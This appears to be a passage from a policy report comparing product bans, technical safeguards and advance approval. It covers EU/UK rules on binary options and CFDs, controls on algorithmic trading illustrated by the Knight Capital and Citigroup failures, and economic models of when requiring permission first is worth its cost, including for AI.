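At 500:1, she starts 5% down because of the fees, and an ordinary price movement within the day can wipe out the rest. At 30:1, the firm must close her position once she has lost half the required margin. If the price jumps too quickly for the firm to do this, as in the last row, the firm bears the remaining €500, because customers can no longer lose more than the money in their CFD account. This protection is rarely needed, but it can prevent very large losses. When Switzerland's central bank suddenly stopped holding down the franc in 2015, one British customer lost £2.7 million on a £200,000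 investment.

The other limits ranged from 20:1 for gold and major share indices to 2:1 for cryptocurrencies. ESMA also banned bonuses and gifts that encourage trading, and required every firm to state in its advertising what percentage of its retail accounts lose money.

ESMA set the leverage limits from each kind of asset's past price movements, aiming for about a 5% chance that a position would be closed out automatically. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used the same method over one trading day. The FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2018) reports the industry's objection that most customers hold a CFD for less than an hour, which would justify limits close to 100:1. The FCA kept the one-day period because people cannot always watch their positions. Both sides could argue about a specific number because price movements are easy to measure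 and decades of records exist.

### Why only one product was banned

ESMA considered the faults of binary options inherent in the product. A firm that sells one usually takes the other side of the bet, sets its price and determines whether it pays out, so it can gain by shifting the closing price or extending the bet by a few milliseconds. The fixed payout also makes binary options of little use for insuring against a loss on something the customer already owns. Lower stakes or a clearer warning would not fix these faults. Much of the harm from CFDs was due to extreme leverage, customer debts and aggressive selling, which rules can limit without banning the product.

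The distinction between binary options and CFDs is less sharp than it sounds. Many CFD firms also profit when their customers lose, and most CFD customers do lose. *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018) soon exempted binary options from the ban if they run for at least 90 days, have a prospectus approved by a regulator, and are fully hedged, meaning that the seller earns only its disclosed fees whether or not the customer wins. The German regulator had received no complaints about products of this kind. ESMA could therefore have written the whole rule as a set of safeguards, although almost none of the short-term binary options then on the market would have met them.

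Weaker safeguards had already failed for CFDs. Firms had to test whether the product was appropriate for a customer, but if it was not, they could warn her and then accept her anyway. The FCA reports that in data covering over 70% of the British market, between 20% and 48% of retail customers failed the test and still traded. It had been trying to improve firms' conduct through supervision since 2009. The firm's software applies the 2018 limits to every trade, regardless of how the customer responds to a warning, whereas a British job applicant rejected by software has to challenge the result before anyone reviews it.

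### Fewer customers, similar odds

The ban almost eliminated the legal market for short-term binary options. ESMA (2020) found little non-compliance and concluded that, in general, the EU no longer had an authorised retail market for them. The RPC, a committee that checks British regulators' cost estimates, noted that only four UK firms had been making these options.

The CFD market shrank. The best figures come from 63 firms with more than 90% of the British market, which gave data for August to October 2017 and for the same months of 2018, when the limits applied. In the earlier period, about 279,000 retail accounts traded each month and together lost £268.4 million. A year later, losses were £77.3 million lower and 72,783 fewer retail customers were active, according to the FCA. Automatic close-outs fell by 99.5%.

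On these figures, losses were about £960 per active account before the limits and £930 after. So most of the fall in losses seems to have come from people who stopped trading with these firms, rather than from better results for those who stayed. Some of the heaviest traders may also have become professional clients. The FCA says it accounted for this when counting customers, but mentions no such adjustment for losses.

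The share of customers who make money remained broadly stable across the EU, according to ESMA. Finance Magnates' *Retail Broker Clients Profitability Reloaded* compared the percentages that 35 brokers published and found that the share of profitable customers had risen from 23.5% to 25.1% in a year. Results improved at 17 brokers and worsened at nine. Finance Magnates also reported Polish data showing that 48% of currency traders made a profit in the first quarter of 2019, compared with about 40% in 2018, but a single quarter's result could be due to chance.

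The FCA had not expected the limits to make more customers profitable. It had examined individual trades at five firms, only one of which had introduced leverage limits. With limits, customers lost about the same percentage of the total value they traded, but traded 28% less. This suggests that leverage limits reduce the amount exposed to poor decisions and fees, without improving customers' judgement. The firm that introduced limits may have had unusual customers, although the result fits ESMA's finding that average trading costs per customer fell significantly.

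Market conditions make the before-and-after figures less reliable. *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1636* (2018) notes that cryptocurrency prices were soaring in August 2017 and that markets were much weaker a year later. A boom attracts new customers and helps more of them make money, so some customers would have left in 2018 even without a new rule.

### What the rules cost firms

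The FCA estimated that permanently banning binary options would cost firms about £17 million a year in revenue, with no significant one-off costs, and save customers up to the same amount. The two figures match because the FCA calculated the firms' lost revenue from their customers' net losses. The ban therefore counts as a gain only if a pound is worth more to the customer than to the firm, or if the money would otherwise have been spent on something useless.

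The CFD rules involve much larger sums. The FCA expected customers to save between £267 million and £451 million a year. It expected firms' profits to fall by up to £55 million, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA Expects up to £55m Drop in 2019-21 Profit*. The fall in profit is surprisingly small, since most of what customers lose goes to the firms. ESMA's temporary limits had already reduced revenue when the FCA made this assessment, which may explain part of the gap. Two large British firms, IG Group and CMC Markets, had reported lower revenue by then, according to LeapRate's *ESMA renews restriction on CFDs for a further three months*.

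Neither estimate quantifies what customers lose from the rules. Some firms told the FCA that people pay trading fees because they enjoy trading, much as others pay to gamble. The minority of customers who make money also earn less at lower leverage. Both groups are false refusals under the CFD rules, but they can still trade if they put down more of their own money, whereas binary options customers had no equivalent choice after the ban.

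Evidence on innovation is limited to a few remarks. One CFD firm told ESMA that it had cut its marketing and innovation budget, and respondents mentioned new charges, such as fees for inactive accounts. New products in this industry were often new ways to offer more leverage, so a smaller innovation budget is not obviously a loss.

### Where the trading went

Both measures covered only retail customers, which gave firms a reason to reclassify them as professionals. An individual can ask for this status if she meets two of three tests, which concern how often she trades, whether she has more than €500,000 in investments and cash, and whether she has worked in finance. The firm must also assess whether she understands the risks. ESMA (2019) objected to advertisements with slogans such as "Enjoy higher leverage as a Pro", and considered even a neutral comparison of the leverage available to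 each group an improper incentive.

This happened more with CFDs than with binary options. According to ESMA, binary options firms had only slightly more professional clients in July 2018 than a year earlier, and the number remained small compared with their former retail business. Under the safeguards, CFD firms still had a large customer base, a sales staff and a product they could advertise, so they could easily offer clients an upgrade to professional status.

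Firms also avoided the limits by moving customers offshore. Some EU firms compared their own leverage with that of a sister company outside the EU, and some groups automatically redirected European visitors to the foreign company's website. Foreign firms also targeted advertisements at people with EU internet addresses. Under EU law, an unauthorised firm may serve a European retail customer only if the customer approaches it entirely on their own initiative, and both decisions prohibited deliberate circumvention. These rules are difficult to enforce against a company on another continent. Nobody knows how many customers left, because in the European figures they look the same as people who gave up trading. The FCA acknowledges that some of the missing activity may have moved abroad.

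Binary options had a worse offshore problem, which was fraud. LeapRate's *The permanent ban on the sale of binary options to retail consumers* reports that British investors lost £87,410 a day to binary options scams in 2017. That is about £32 million a year, nearly twice what the FCA expected its ban to save. A ban cannot stop criminals who were never authorised, but the FCA argued that it might still reduce fraud, presumably because people can learn that any such offer is suspect. A customer judging a CFD advertisement, by contrast, has to know the leverage limit and which company in the group she is dealing with.

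Substitute products posed the biggest problem for the rules. ESMA's CFD decision did not cover turbo certificates, which track an asset's price much as CFDs do but become worthless if the price crosses a set barrier. In the FCA's example, the FTSE share index stands at 7,070 and the barrier at 7,000. A customer pays £70 for a contract that moves with the index at £1 a point. She can lose only £70, but her leverage is 101:1. Under the new limit for major indices, the same position would require £353.50. Among British customers who traded turbo certificates, 67% of accounts lost money and the average result was a loss of £2,620, so the FCA proposed applying the CFD safeguards to turbo certificates as well.

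ESMA's measures each lasted three months. ESMA renewed them three times and let them lapse in July 2019, after most national regulators had adopted permanent rules. Some countries have since extended those rules. In 2023 Spain proposed to ban CFD advertising and sponsorship and to require margin protections for other risky derivatives, according to the *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2023). The original safeguards had evidently not been enough, since Spanish customers were still losing money at high rates.

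### Two unequal products

The ban stopped legal sales more completely, while the safeguards kept a legal market that regulators could observe. But ESMA chose the ban for the product it considered worse, so we cannot infer from the difference in results what either rule would have done to the other product. British customers were also losing about £1.07 billion a year on CFDs, some 60 times the £17 million at stake in binary options, so a ban on CFDs would have given far more customers a reason to look for an offshore seller and far more firms a reason to invent a substitute.

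From October 2018, ESMA exempted long-term, hedged binary options from its ban, while the FCA included them in its permanent ban from 2 April 2019 to prevent a market from developing. Nobody was selling these products in Britain beforehand, so there are no earlier British sales or losses to use in a fairer comparison between German customers, who can buy them, and British customers, who cannot.

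## Automated trading: permission with hard technical limits

The leverage caps on CFDs work because the firm's software applies them to every trade. Stock market regulators take the same approach to programs that trade on their own, often faster than a person could check the orders. A firm can use a trading program without a regulator's approval, but it must put automatic limits between the program and the exchange. These limits are legally binding, unlike the American guidance on banks' models.

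### The case for checking orders first

Only brokers can send orders directly to an American stock exchange. In the 2000s some let customers such as hedge funds use their access to send orders without any check by the broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, cited an estimate that this "naked" access accounted for 38% of daily share trading.

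The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the staff take two minutes to notice, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. On 30 September 2008, many mistaken orders from a single firm briefly cut Google's share price by 93%. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American markets fell more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered.

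In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires every order to pass through checks that the broker controls. The rule sets safeguards and includes one outright ban, on naked access, in which customers' orders reach the market without those checks. The EU's version is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6. It has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

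### From the program to the exchange

Under RTS 6, a firm must test a new trading program away from the live market, including under stressed conditions, before someone chosen by senior management authorises its release. The firm also sets limits in advance on how many products the program may trade, how large its orders and positions may become, and how many exchanges it may use. It must repeat the tests and the authorisation for a substantial update, but no outside official has to agree to either.

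Once the program is running, pre-trade controls check each order before it leaves the firm. Suppose a program should buy 1,000 shares at $20 but tries to buy 100,000 at $30. A limit on how far the order's price may differ from the market price would block it, as would a $500,000 limit on the order's value. Neither limit helps if the program sends the correct $20,000 order 500 times. Rule 15c3-5 therefore also requires a cap on the firm's total exposure, and RTS 6 requires that a strategy switch off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a staff member turns it back on.

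RTS 6 also requires the trader and an independent risk team to monitor the program in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The faulty program in the SEC's example would send 5,000 orders worth $30 million in five seconds, so alerts cannot replace the automatic limits. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once with a "kill functionality", or kill switch, though this does not undo trades that have already gone through.

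Every year the firm must assess its own systems and test them at twice the highest volume of the past six months. In the United States, the broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Exchanges provide the last safeguard. Since 2013, American exchanges have kept each share's price within a band around its recent average, and they pause trading in the share for five minutes if its price stays stuck at the edge of the band. They halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%. They close for the day if it falls 20%.

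### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares and had been subject to Rule 15c3-5 for a year when its software failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until a counter showed the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

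In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

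When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. Staff saw a huge position building up but could not find the cause. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made those servers start Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions.

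The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped their growth almost immediately. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system failed.

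The error also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume. This gave the SEC good evidence that mistaken trades can move prices dramatically. The *Regulatory Report Card* (2014) from the Mercatus Center, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, describes the SEC's rule as based on a "presumption" that they can.

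Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the error had cost the firm. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released software and limited its trading.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A decade later, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, creating a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. Because a data feed was down, the system had multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

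A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could override most of them with one click, and did. The rest were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and they removed $248 billion of orders. A second window showed the correct value of the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The next system rejected another $7 billion and began selling the remaining shares in small portions, as it would with any large order. Its controls soon suspended orders worth $163 billion. At 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader noticed a strange figure on a risk screen. Cancelling everything took several attempts and was not complete until 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell to just over 4% below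 its previous close, and the bank lost $48 million.

Both firms had most of the required safeguards on paper, as the table shows.

| Safeguard | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | Did not cover the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened | Suspended only eight orders, because the bank had raised it from 5% to 15% in March 2020 and not reviewed it since |
| Size limit | Not connected to the order system | Worked for the largest single orders, but London had no hard limit on a whole basket |
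| Testing | None for the old code after the 2005 change | Covered each system separately, but not an order's path through all of them |
| Monitoring | A screen that showed positions but not their limits, and gave no alerts | The team on duty did not escalate 284 alerts, and a second team's system filtered out most of its warnings |
| Stopping | No procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Worked after several attempts |

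The controls that worked at Citigroup were automatic, and nobody could dismiss them. The second monitoring team e-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard limit to whole baskets since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the largest financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million in the PRA's first case under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). Together the fines exceeded the trading loss but came two years after the error.

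The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also shows that the regulator had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year an exchange rejected one of the bank's orders for exceeding its €20 million limit. To get around the limit, staff split the order in two and sent the first part back with no limit on the price, which cost the bank $2.7 million. By 2022 Citigroup had fixed most of the problems that its own auditors and compliance staff had found, but it had not added the missing basket limit.

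### What the limits cost

In 2010 the SEC estimated that complying with Rule 15c3-5 would cost 1,375 brokers a total of $114.4 million up front and $112.9 million a year, or about $82,000 a year each. Firms that commented on the proposal estimated that technology alone would cost between $500,000 and more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its figure was an average and that most brokers already had nearly everything they needed. Knight also believed that it complied, so closer checks might have shown that some of those brokers needed more expensive changes.

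The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) puts the yearly cost at $46.1 million for 500 brokers, or about $92,000 each. That includes $20,500 per broker for hardware and software, the same as in 2010. Trading technology has changed a lot since then, so the SEC probably reused the number without measuring it again.

Knight's $460 million loss alone would have covered the industry's running costs under the rule for four years, based on the 2010 estimate. That comparison overstates the rule's benefit, partly because the rule did not prevent the loss, and also because much of the money went to the traders on the other side, so the economy as a whole lost less than Knight did.

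The SEC acknowledged that checking every order would slow trading, might make shares harder to trade and could limit the activity of some small trading firms. These are the most likely harms to innovation, and the SEC did not quantify them.

### Market quality and crashes since the rules

Trading programs have probably made ordinary trading cheaper. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automated price quotes in 2003 and found that the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares narrowed as algorithms traded them more. This is evidence against banning algorithms, but the study predates Rule 15c3-5 and so can't show whether the rule's limits work.

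The effects of the limits themselves are harder to measure. Rule 15c3-5 covered the whole American market at once, leaving no unaffected brokers for comparison, and exchanges introduced new trading halts in the same period.

The halts have had mixed results. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, American exchanges stopped all trading four times in ten days, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. On 24 August 2015, they paused individual shares and funds 1,278 times. Traders could not tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading, and some funds sold for far less than the value of their holdings. A halt gives people time to find an error, but it also leaves other traders without prices they rely on.

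### What supervisors find when they look

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. The weaknesses were mainly in work that depends on people. Some firms tested their programs against too few market conditions, some had compliance staff who knew too little about the algorithms to challenge them, and some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6. The FCA required two firms to provide attestations, which are formal assurances of improvement, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

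This is a better result than New York City or the ICO found for hiring software, although ten firms are a small sample and the FCA started from the firms' own documents. Trading firms also have a stronger reason to comply than employers do, because they lose their own money if a program goes wrong, while an employer may never notice that its software rejected a good candidate.

National regulators in the EU had been applying RTS 6 differently, including its rules on pre-trade controls and testing. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) issued a briefing that aims to make their supervision more consistent and also touches on the growing use of AI in trading. The briefing followed a 2024 joint check of firms' controls, which Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* links to the 2022 crash in Nordic markets. The briefing is not binding, as the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the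 EU* points out.

### Why regulators do not approve algorithms

Some officials and politicians wanted stricter rules. In 2012 the European Parliament voted to require every order to stay open for at least half a second, which would have ended the fastest kinds of trading, but the final law left out this requirement. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, proposed that certain automated traders register with it and keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Firms objected that a leak could expose their most valuable secrets. The CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles instead.

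Approving the algorithms in advance would probably not have prevented the accident at Knight or the one at Citigroup, though supporters of stricter rules can point out that both firms largely assessed themselves. An official who examined Knight's new code would have seen a program that worked, as it did on seven servers. Citigroup's selling algorithm worked as designed but was given an absurd instruction. Approval would also have delayed routine updates, including repairs.

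An outside check of the limits would have been more useful. An inspector could have sent Knight's order system a test order that breached the $2 million limit and seen that nothing stopped it. Both firms got outside reviews of their controls only after the accidents. Some of the firms in the FCA's 2025 review pay external auditors to check their self-assessments, and the auditors often find something to fix.

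Safeguards suit trading partly because its typical accidents are well known: a wrong price, a wrong size or a repeated order. Each involves a number that a computer can check against a limit in far less than a second. The check works even if nobody understands the strategy behind the order, so it is tempting to use similar limits for AI agents. Somebody still has to choose the limit, as Citigroup's forgotten 15% shows.

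Exchanges can also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled about 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had been trading. They are reluctant to cancel many more, because the other parties traded in good faith and may already have resold the shares. After Knight's error, they cancelled trades in only six stocks.

Finally, orders for a share pass through a few exchanges, which can stop everyone from trading it even if the firm at fault has not noticed its mistake. This works best in the United States, where the exchanges halt together. European exchanges must also be able to halt trading, but each halts only its own market. Citigroup's orders went to exchanges in 13 countries, and no single operator could have stopped them all.

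## When requiring permission first is worth its cost

Exchanges can stop a faulty trading program within minutes and cancel some of its trades, so letting firms run trading programs without a regulator's approval carries fairly little risk. Economists have tried to work out more generally when it is better to check a product first and when to deal with the harm afterwards. Many of their models compare advance rules with liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it. The comparison partly applies to safeguards-based rules because, like liability, they mostly rely on somebody complaining or suing.

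### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four conditions that determine whether advance rules or liability works better. The table applies them to the woman whose loan the software refused.

| Condition | Advance rules do better if | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The regulator knows more than the firm | Favours liability, because the lender knows its program best |
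| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed what the firm owns | Favours liability, because one wrong refusal costs little compared with a lender's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims rarely sue | Favours advance rules, because she has no way of knowing that the score was wrong |
| Administrative cost | Checking every firm is cheaper than handling the cases of harm | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because liability costs nothing to administer until harm occurs, but is expensive afterwards. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that legal and related costs are at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. Small harms therefore go unpunished. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant £300 and a lawsuit costs £2,000, she will not sue, even if the lender could have prevented the mistake for £3.

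Courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only one victim in four sues, awarding four times the harm gives the firm the right incentive, provided it can pay. A firm with £100 million loses no more by causing £10 billion of harm than by causing £100 million, so liability is also a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed what the firm can pay.

Advance rules have a different weakness. A regulator who cannot tell safe firms from dangerous ones has to set the same standard for both. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) sets out this problem mathematically. Suppose one firm could cause an accident costing 100 and another an accident costing 900, and spending *x* on precautions reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*). The table gives the results for these invented figures.

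| Rule | Precautions, safer firm | Precautions, more dangerous firm | Total cost of precautions and expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9 | 29 | 78 |
| One standard for both | 21.4 | 21.4 | 87.4 |
| Liability, 25% chance of a lawsuit | 4 | 14 | 98 |
| Liability, 64% chance of a lawsuit | 7 | 23 | 80 |
| Liability (64%) plus a standard of 9 | 9 | 23 | 79.5 |

Liability works better than the standard when lawsuits are likely, and using both works slightly better than liability alone. With both, the regulator can set a low standard that suits the safer firm, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous firm do more than the standard requires. When the chance of a lawsuit is 25%, liability adds nothing to the best standard. The model fits Rogers's explanation for the injury figures of reclassified medical devices, which is that large companies took more care once patients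 could sue them more easily.

The model assumes that courts judge correctly. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that when courts make errors, firms cannot predict what they will owe, and some never enter the market. A standard set in advance can then increase innovation if it specifies what firms must do to avoid liability.

### The price of waiting for approval

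Shavell's conditions don't include the good that a product would have done while it waited for approval. A simple calculation can add it. Suppose a new product is harmful with probability *p*. A harmful product costs society *H* a month until someone stops it after a detection lag of *L* months, and a good one brings a benefit of *B* a month. Approval delays the product by *T* months, costs *C* and misses a share *q* of harmful products. If the regulator never refuses a good product, approval is better than immediate sale when

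(1 − *q*) × *p* × *H* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B* × *T* + *C*

The left side is the harm that approval prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost to the delay plus the cost of the process.

For example, a product might have a 10% chance of being harmful and bring benefits of £10 million a month if it is good. Approval takes 12 months and costs £8 million, and without approval it takes six months to stop a harmful product. Requiring approval then has an expected cost of 0.9 × 10 × 12 + 8 = £116 million. A perfect test would prevent expected harm of 0.1 × 6 × *H*, where *H* is the harm a harmful product does each month, in millions of pounds. For approval to be worth its cost, *H* must exceed about £193 million, roughly 19 times the monthly benefit of a good product. If the test misses half of the harmful products, *H* must exceed about £387 million, or roughly 39 times that benefit.

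These ratios are high mainly because nine out of ten products are good and all of them have to wait. If half the products were harmful, the threshold with a perfect test would fall to about £23 million.

If the regulator wrongly refused 5% of good products, each of which would have been useful for another four years after approval, the threshold for *H* would rise from £193 million to £229 million. The calculation leaves out how firms respond. Some would stop developing good products because approval is expensive, while others would decide not to submit bad ones. Isakov and colleagues weigh the same two errors in drug approval, but they assume that an approval system exists and calculate only how strict it should be.

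### When the product changes before approval arrives

Now suppose the firm replaces the product every six months while approval still takes 12. By the time the regulator approves a version, the firm has replaced it twice. The firm can never legally sell its current version, so requiring approval before use has become a permanent ban on current versions. If the firm sells the approved version instead, its customers will always be a year behind.

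The quality of the test no longer matters, because the result always arrives too late. The ban is better than free sale only if the average version does more harm than good. If people use a harmful version for its whole six months, this happens when *H* exceeds £90 million. At that value, the expected harm (0.1 × £90 million) equals the expected benefit (0.9 × £10 million).

A faster decision would help much more than a better test. With a perfect test that took three months, requiring approval would be better than allowing immediate sale once *H* exceeded about £58 million, and good versions would still be on sale for half their useful lives. But the firm would pay the £8 million again for every version. Approving a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for some AI devices, avoids most of that cost if the firm can predict its changes.

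### What poor knowledge of the hazard does

Poor knowledge of a hazard does not necessarily favour approval. It lengthens the detection lag, because people don't know which symptoms to look for or what caused them, but it also makes the test miss more harmful products, because the regulator doesn't know what to test for. The table keeps all the other figures from the example.

| Detection lag | Share of harmful products the test misses | Approval is better if *H* exceeds |
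|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | £193 million |
| 12 months | None | £97 million |
| 12 months | Half | £193 million |
| 12 months | 90% | £967 million |

Doubling the detection lag halves the threshold, but a test that misses half of the harmful products doubles it, so the two effects cancel out in the third row. In the last row, approval delays every good product by a year and catches one harmful product in ten.

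Approval therefore helps most when a harm is hard to notice in use but easy to find in a test, as with the heart attacks caused by Vioxx. Knight's software fault, by contrast, was obvious within minutes of use, but a test of the new code would probably have missed it.

Poor knowledge also affects Shavell's first condition. Firms usually know their products better than regulators do, which favours liability, but this advantage is small if the firm doesn't understand the hazard either. In an extension of Shavell's model, the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not, so an advance standard can correct firms that underestimate it. A regulator might have such knowledge if it sees test results from every firm in an industry, but probably not if it only reads each firm's own account.

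### Harm that continues after someone finds it

Harm often continues after someone detects it, but the calculation so far assumes that it stops. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of petrol cars. People have known for decades that they pollute more than electric cars, but large-scale switching began only recently.

Suppose half of harmful products stay in use for ten years after someone discovers the fault. The average harmful product then does damage for 66 months instead of six, and the threshold for a perfect test falls from £193 million to about £18 million. Even a test that missed 90% of harmful products would be worthwhile above £176 million. Irreversible harm is the best argument for requiring permission when knowledge is poor, because it can make even a weak test worth its cost.

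It can also justify waiting without a test if information arrives in the meantime. If other countries' experience revealed half of the harmful products within a year, waiting would be worthwhile above about £33 million in this example. If nobody learned anything during the year, waiting would cost £108 million in lost benefits and prevent no harm. Learning from other countries also requires at least one of them to allow the products sooner.

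*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology, such as generative AI, that every sector of the economy could use. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. In that case, which the paper calls a disaster, some sectors would be unable to switch back. A planner who wants the best result for society adopts the technology in a sector only when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it.

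In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back when it does. For a sector in the middle of the paper's range of damages, being stuck would mean discounted future losses worth almost 200 years of its present output. The chance that a disaster happens in the first year and the sector cannot switch back is only 0.5%, but the expected loss is still nearly a full year's output. If no disaster happens, the chance that one ever will falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40, and the planner gradually allows more sectors to use the technology, starting with the least dangerous.

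Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%. Faster progress slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Faster progress also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress speeds up adoption instead.

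Part of the delay comes from the assumption, unrelated to danger, that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. In the slower case it is only about 13% better after 20 years, so adopting it early brings little benefit. The figures for the risk and the damage are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain they are.

In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sector-specific taxes could correct this, but the government would need detailed information about each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to use it. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than no regulation if firms ignore part of the damage. The proof does not show which sectors the ban should cover or how long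 it should last, and a badly chosen ban could still be worse than no ban.

### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

The most important assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence*, replies that if people learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. An earlier version, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are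 hard to assess in a laboratory.

In Gans's model of two competing technologies, people learn whether a technology is harmful by using it. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being harmful. If nobody uses one of them, its chance stays at 20%. If half the economy uses it for a period and nobody observes harm, the chance falls to 11%, and if the whole economy does so, it falls to zero. In this model, liability often does better than advance restrictions because it makes firms take possible harm into account without keeping the technology off the market.

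That result depends on assumptions that favour early use. Firms can switch technologies freely in each period, and the model limits the harm to at most twice the value of one step of technical progress. These assumptions rule out the lasting disasters on which Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends. As an example of irreversibility, they suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after finding that the technology harms learning. Both sides' lists therefore include education. If a harm appears only once a technology is in use, and that use is hard to reverse, neither waiting nor rapid adoption is attractive.

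Limited use may be better than either requiring approval first or allowing full sale immediately. Suppose the firm in the earlier example may sell to only 5% of customers for the first six months, and the harm stops when someone detects it. This limit costs about £51 million in lost benefits, less than half the cost of approval, and prevents 95% of the harm. It is better than immediate full sale once *H* exceeds £90 million. But this result requires the fault to show up as quickly among 5% of customers as among all of them, which is unlikely for a rare harm or one that appears only when many people use the product at once.

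Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should go to great lengths to keep their options open if transformative AI is possible. Being able to detect harm early and withdraw a product would serve that aim, but also weaken the case for requiring permission first.

### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

A regulator can also approve a product, monitor it and withdraw it later. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study how best to combine these powers with liability. In their model, a product is either good or bad for society. Testing it before sale costs money, while using it provides free information but causes harm if the product is bad.

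An ideal regulator would use three thresholds. In a made-up example, it might abandon a product when the chance that the product is good falls below 30%, allow its sale when that chance rises above 80%, and withdraw it if the chance later falls below 50%. A product with a 40% chance of being good may be worth testing further even though it is not worth keeping on sale.

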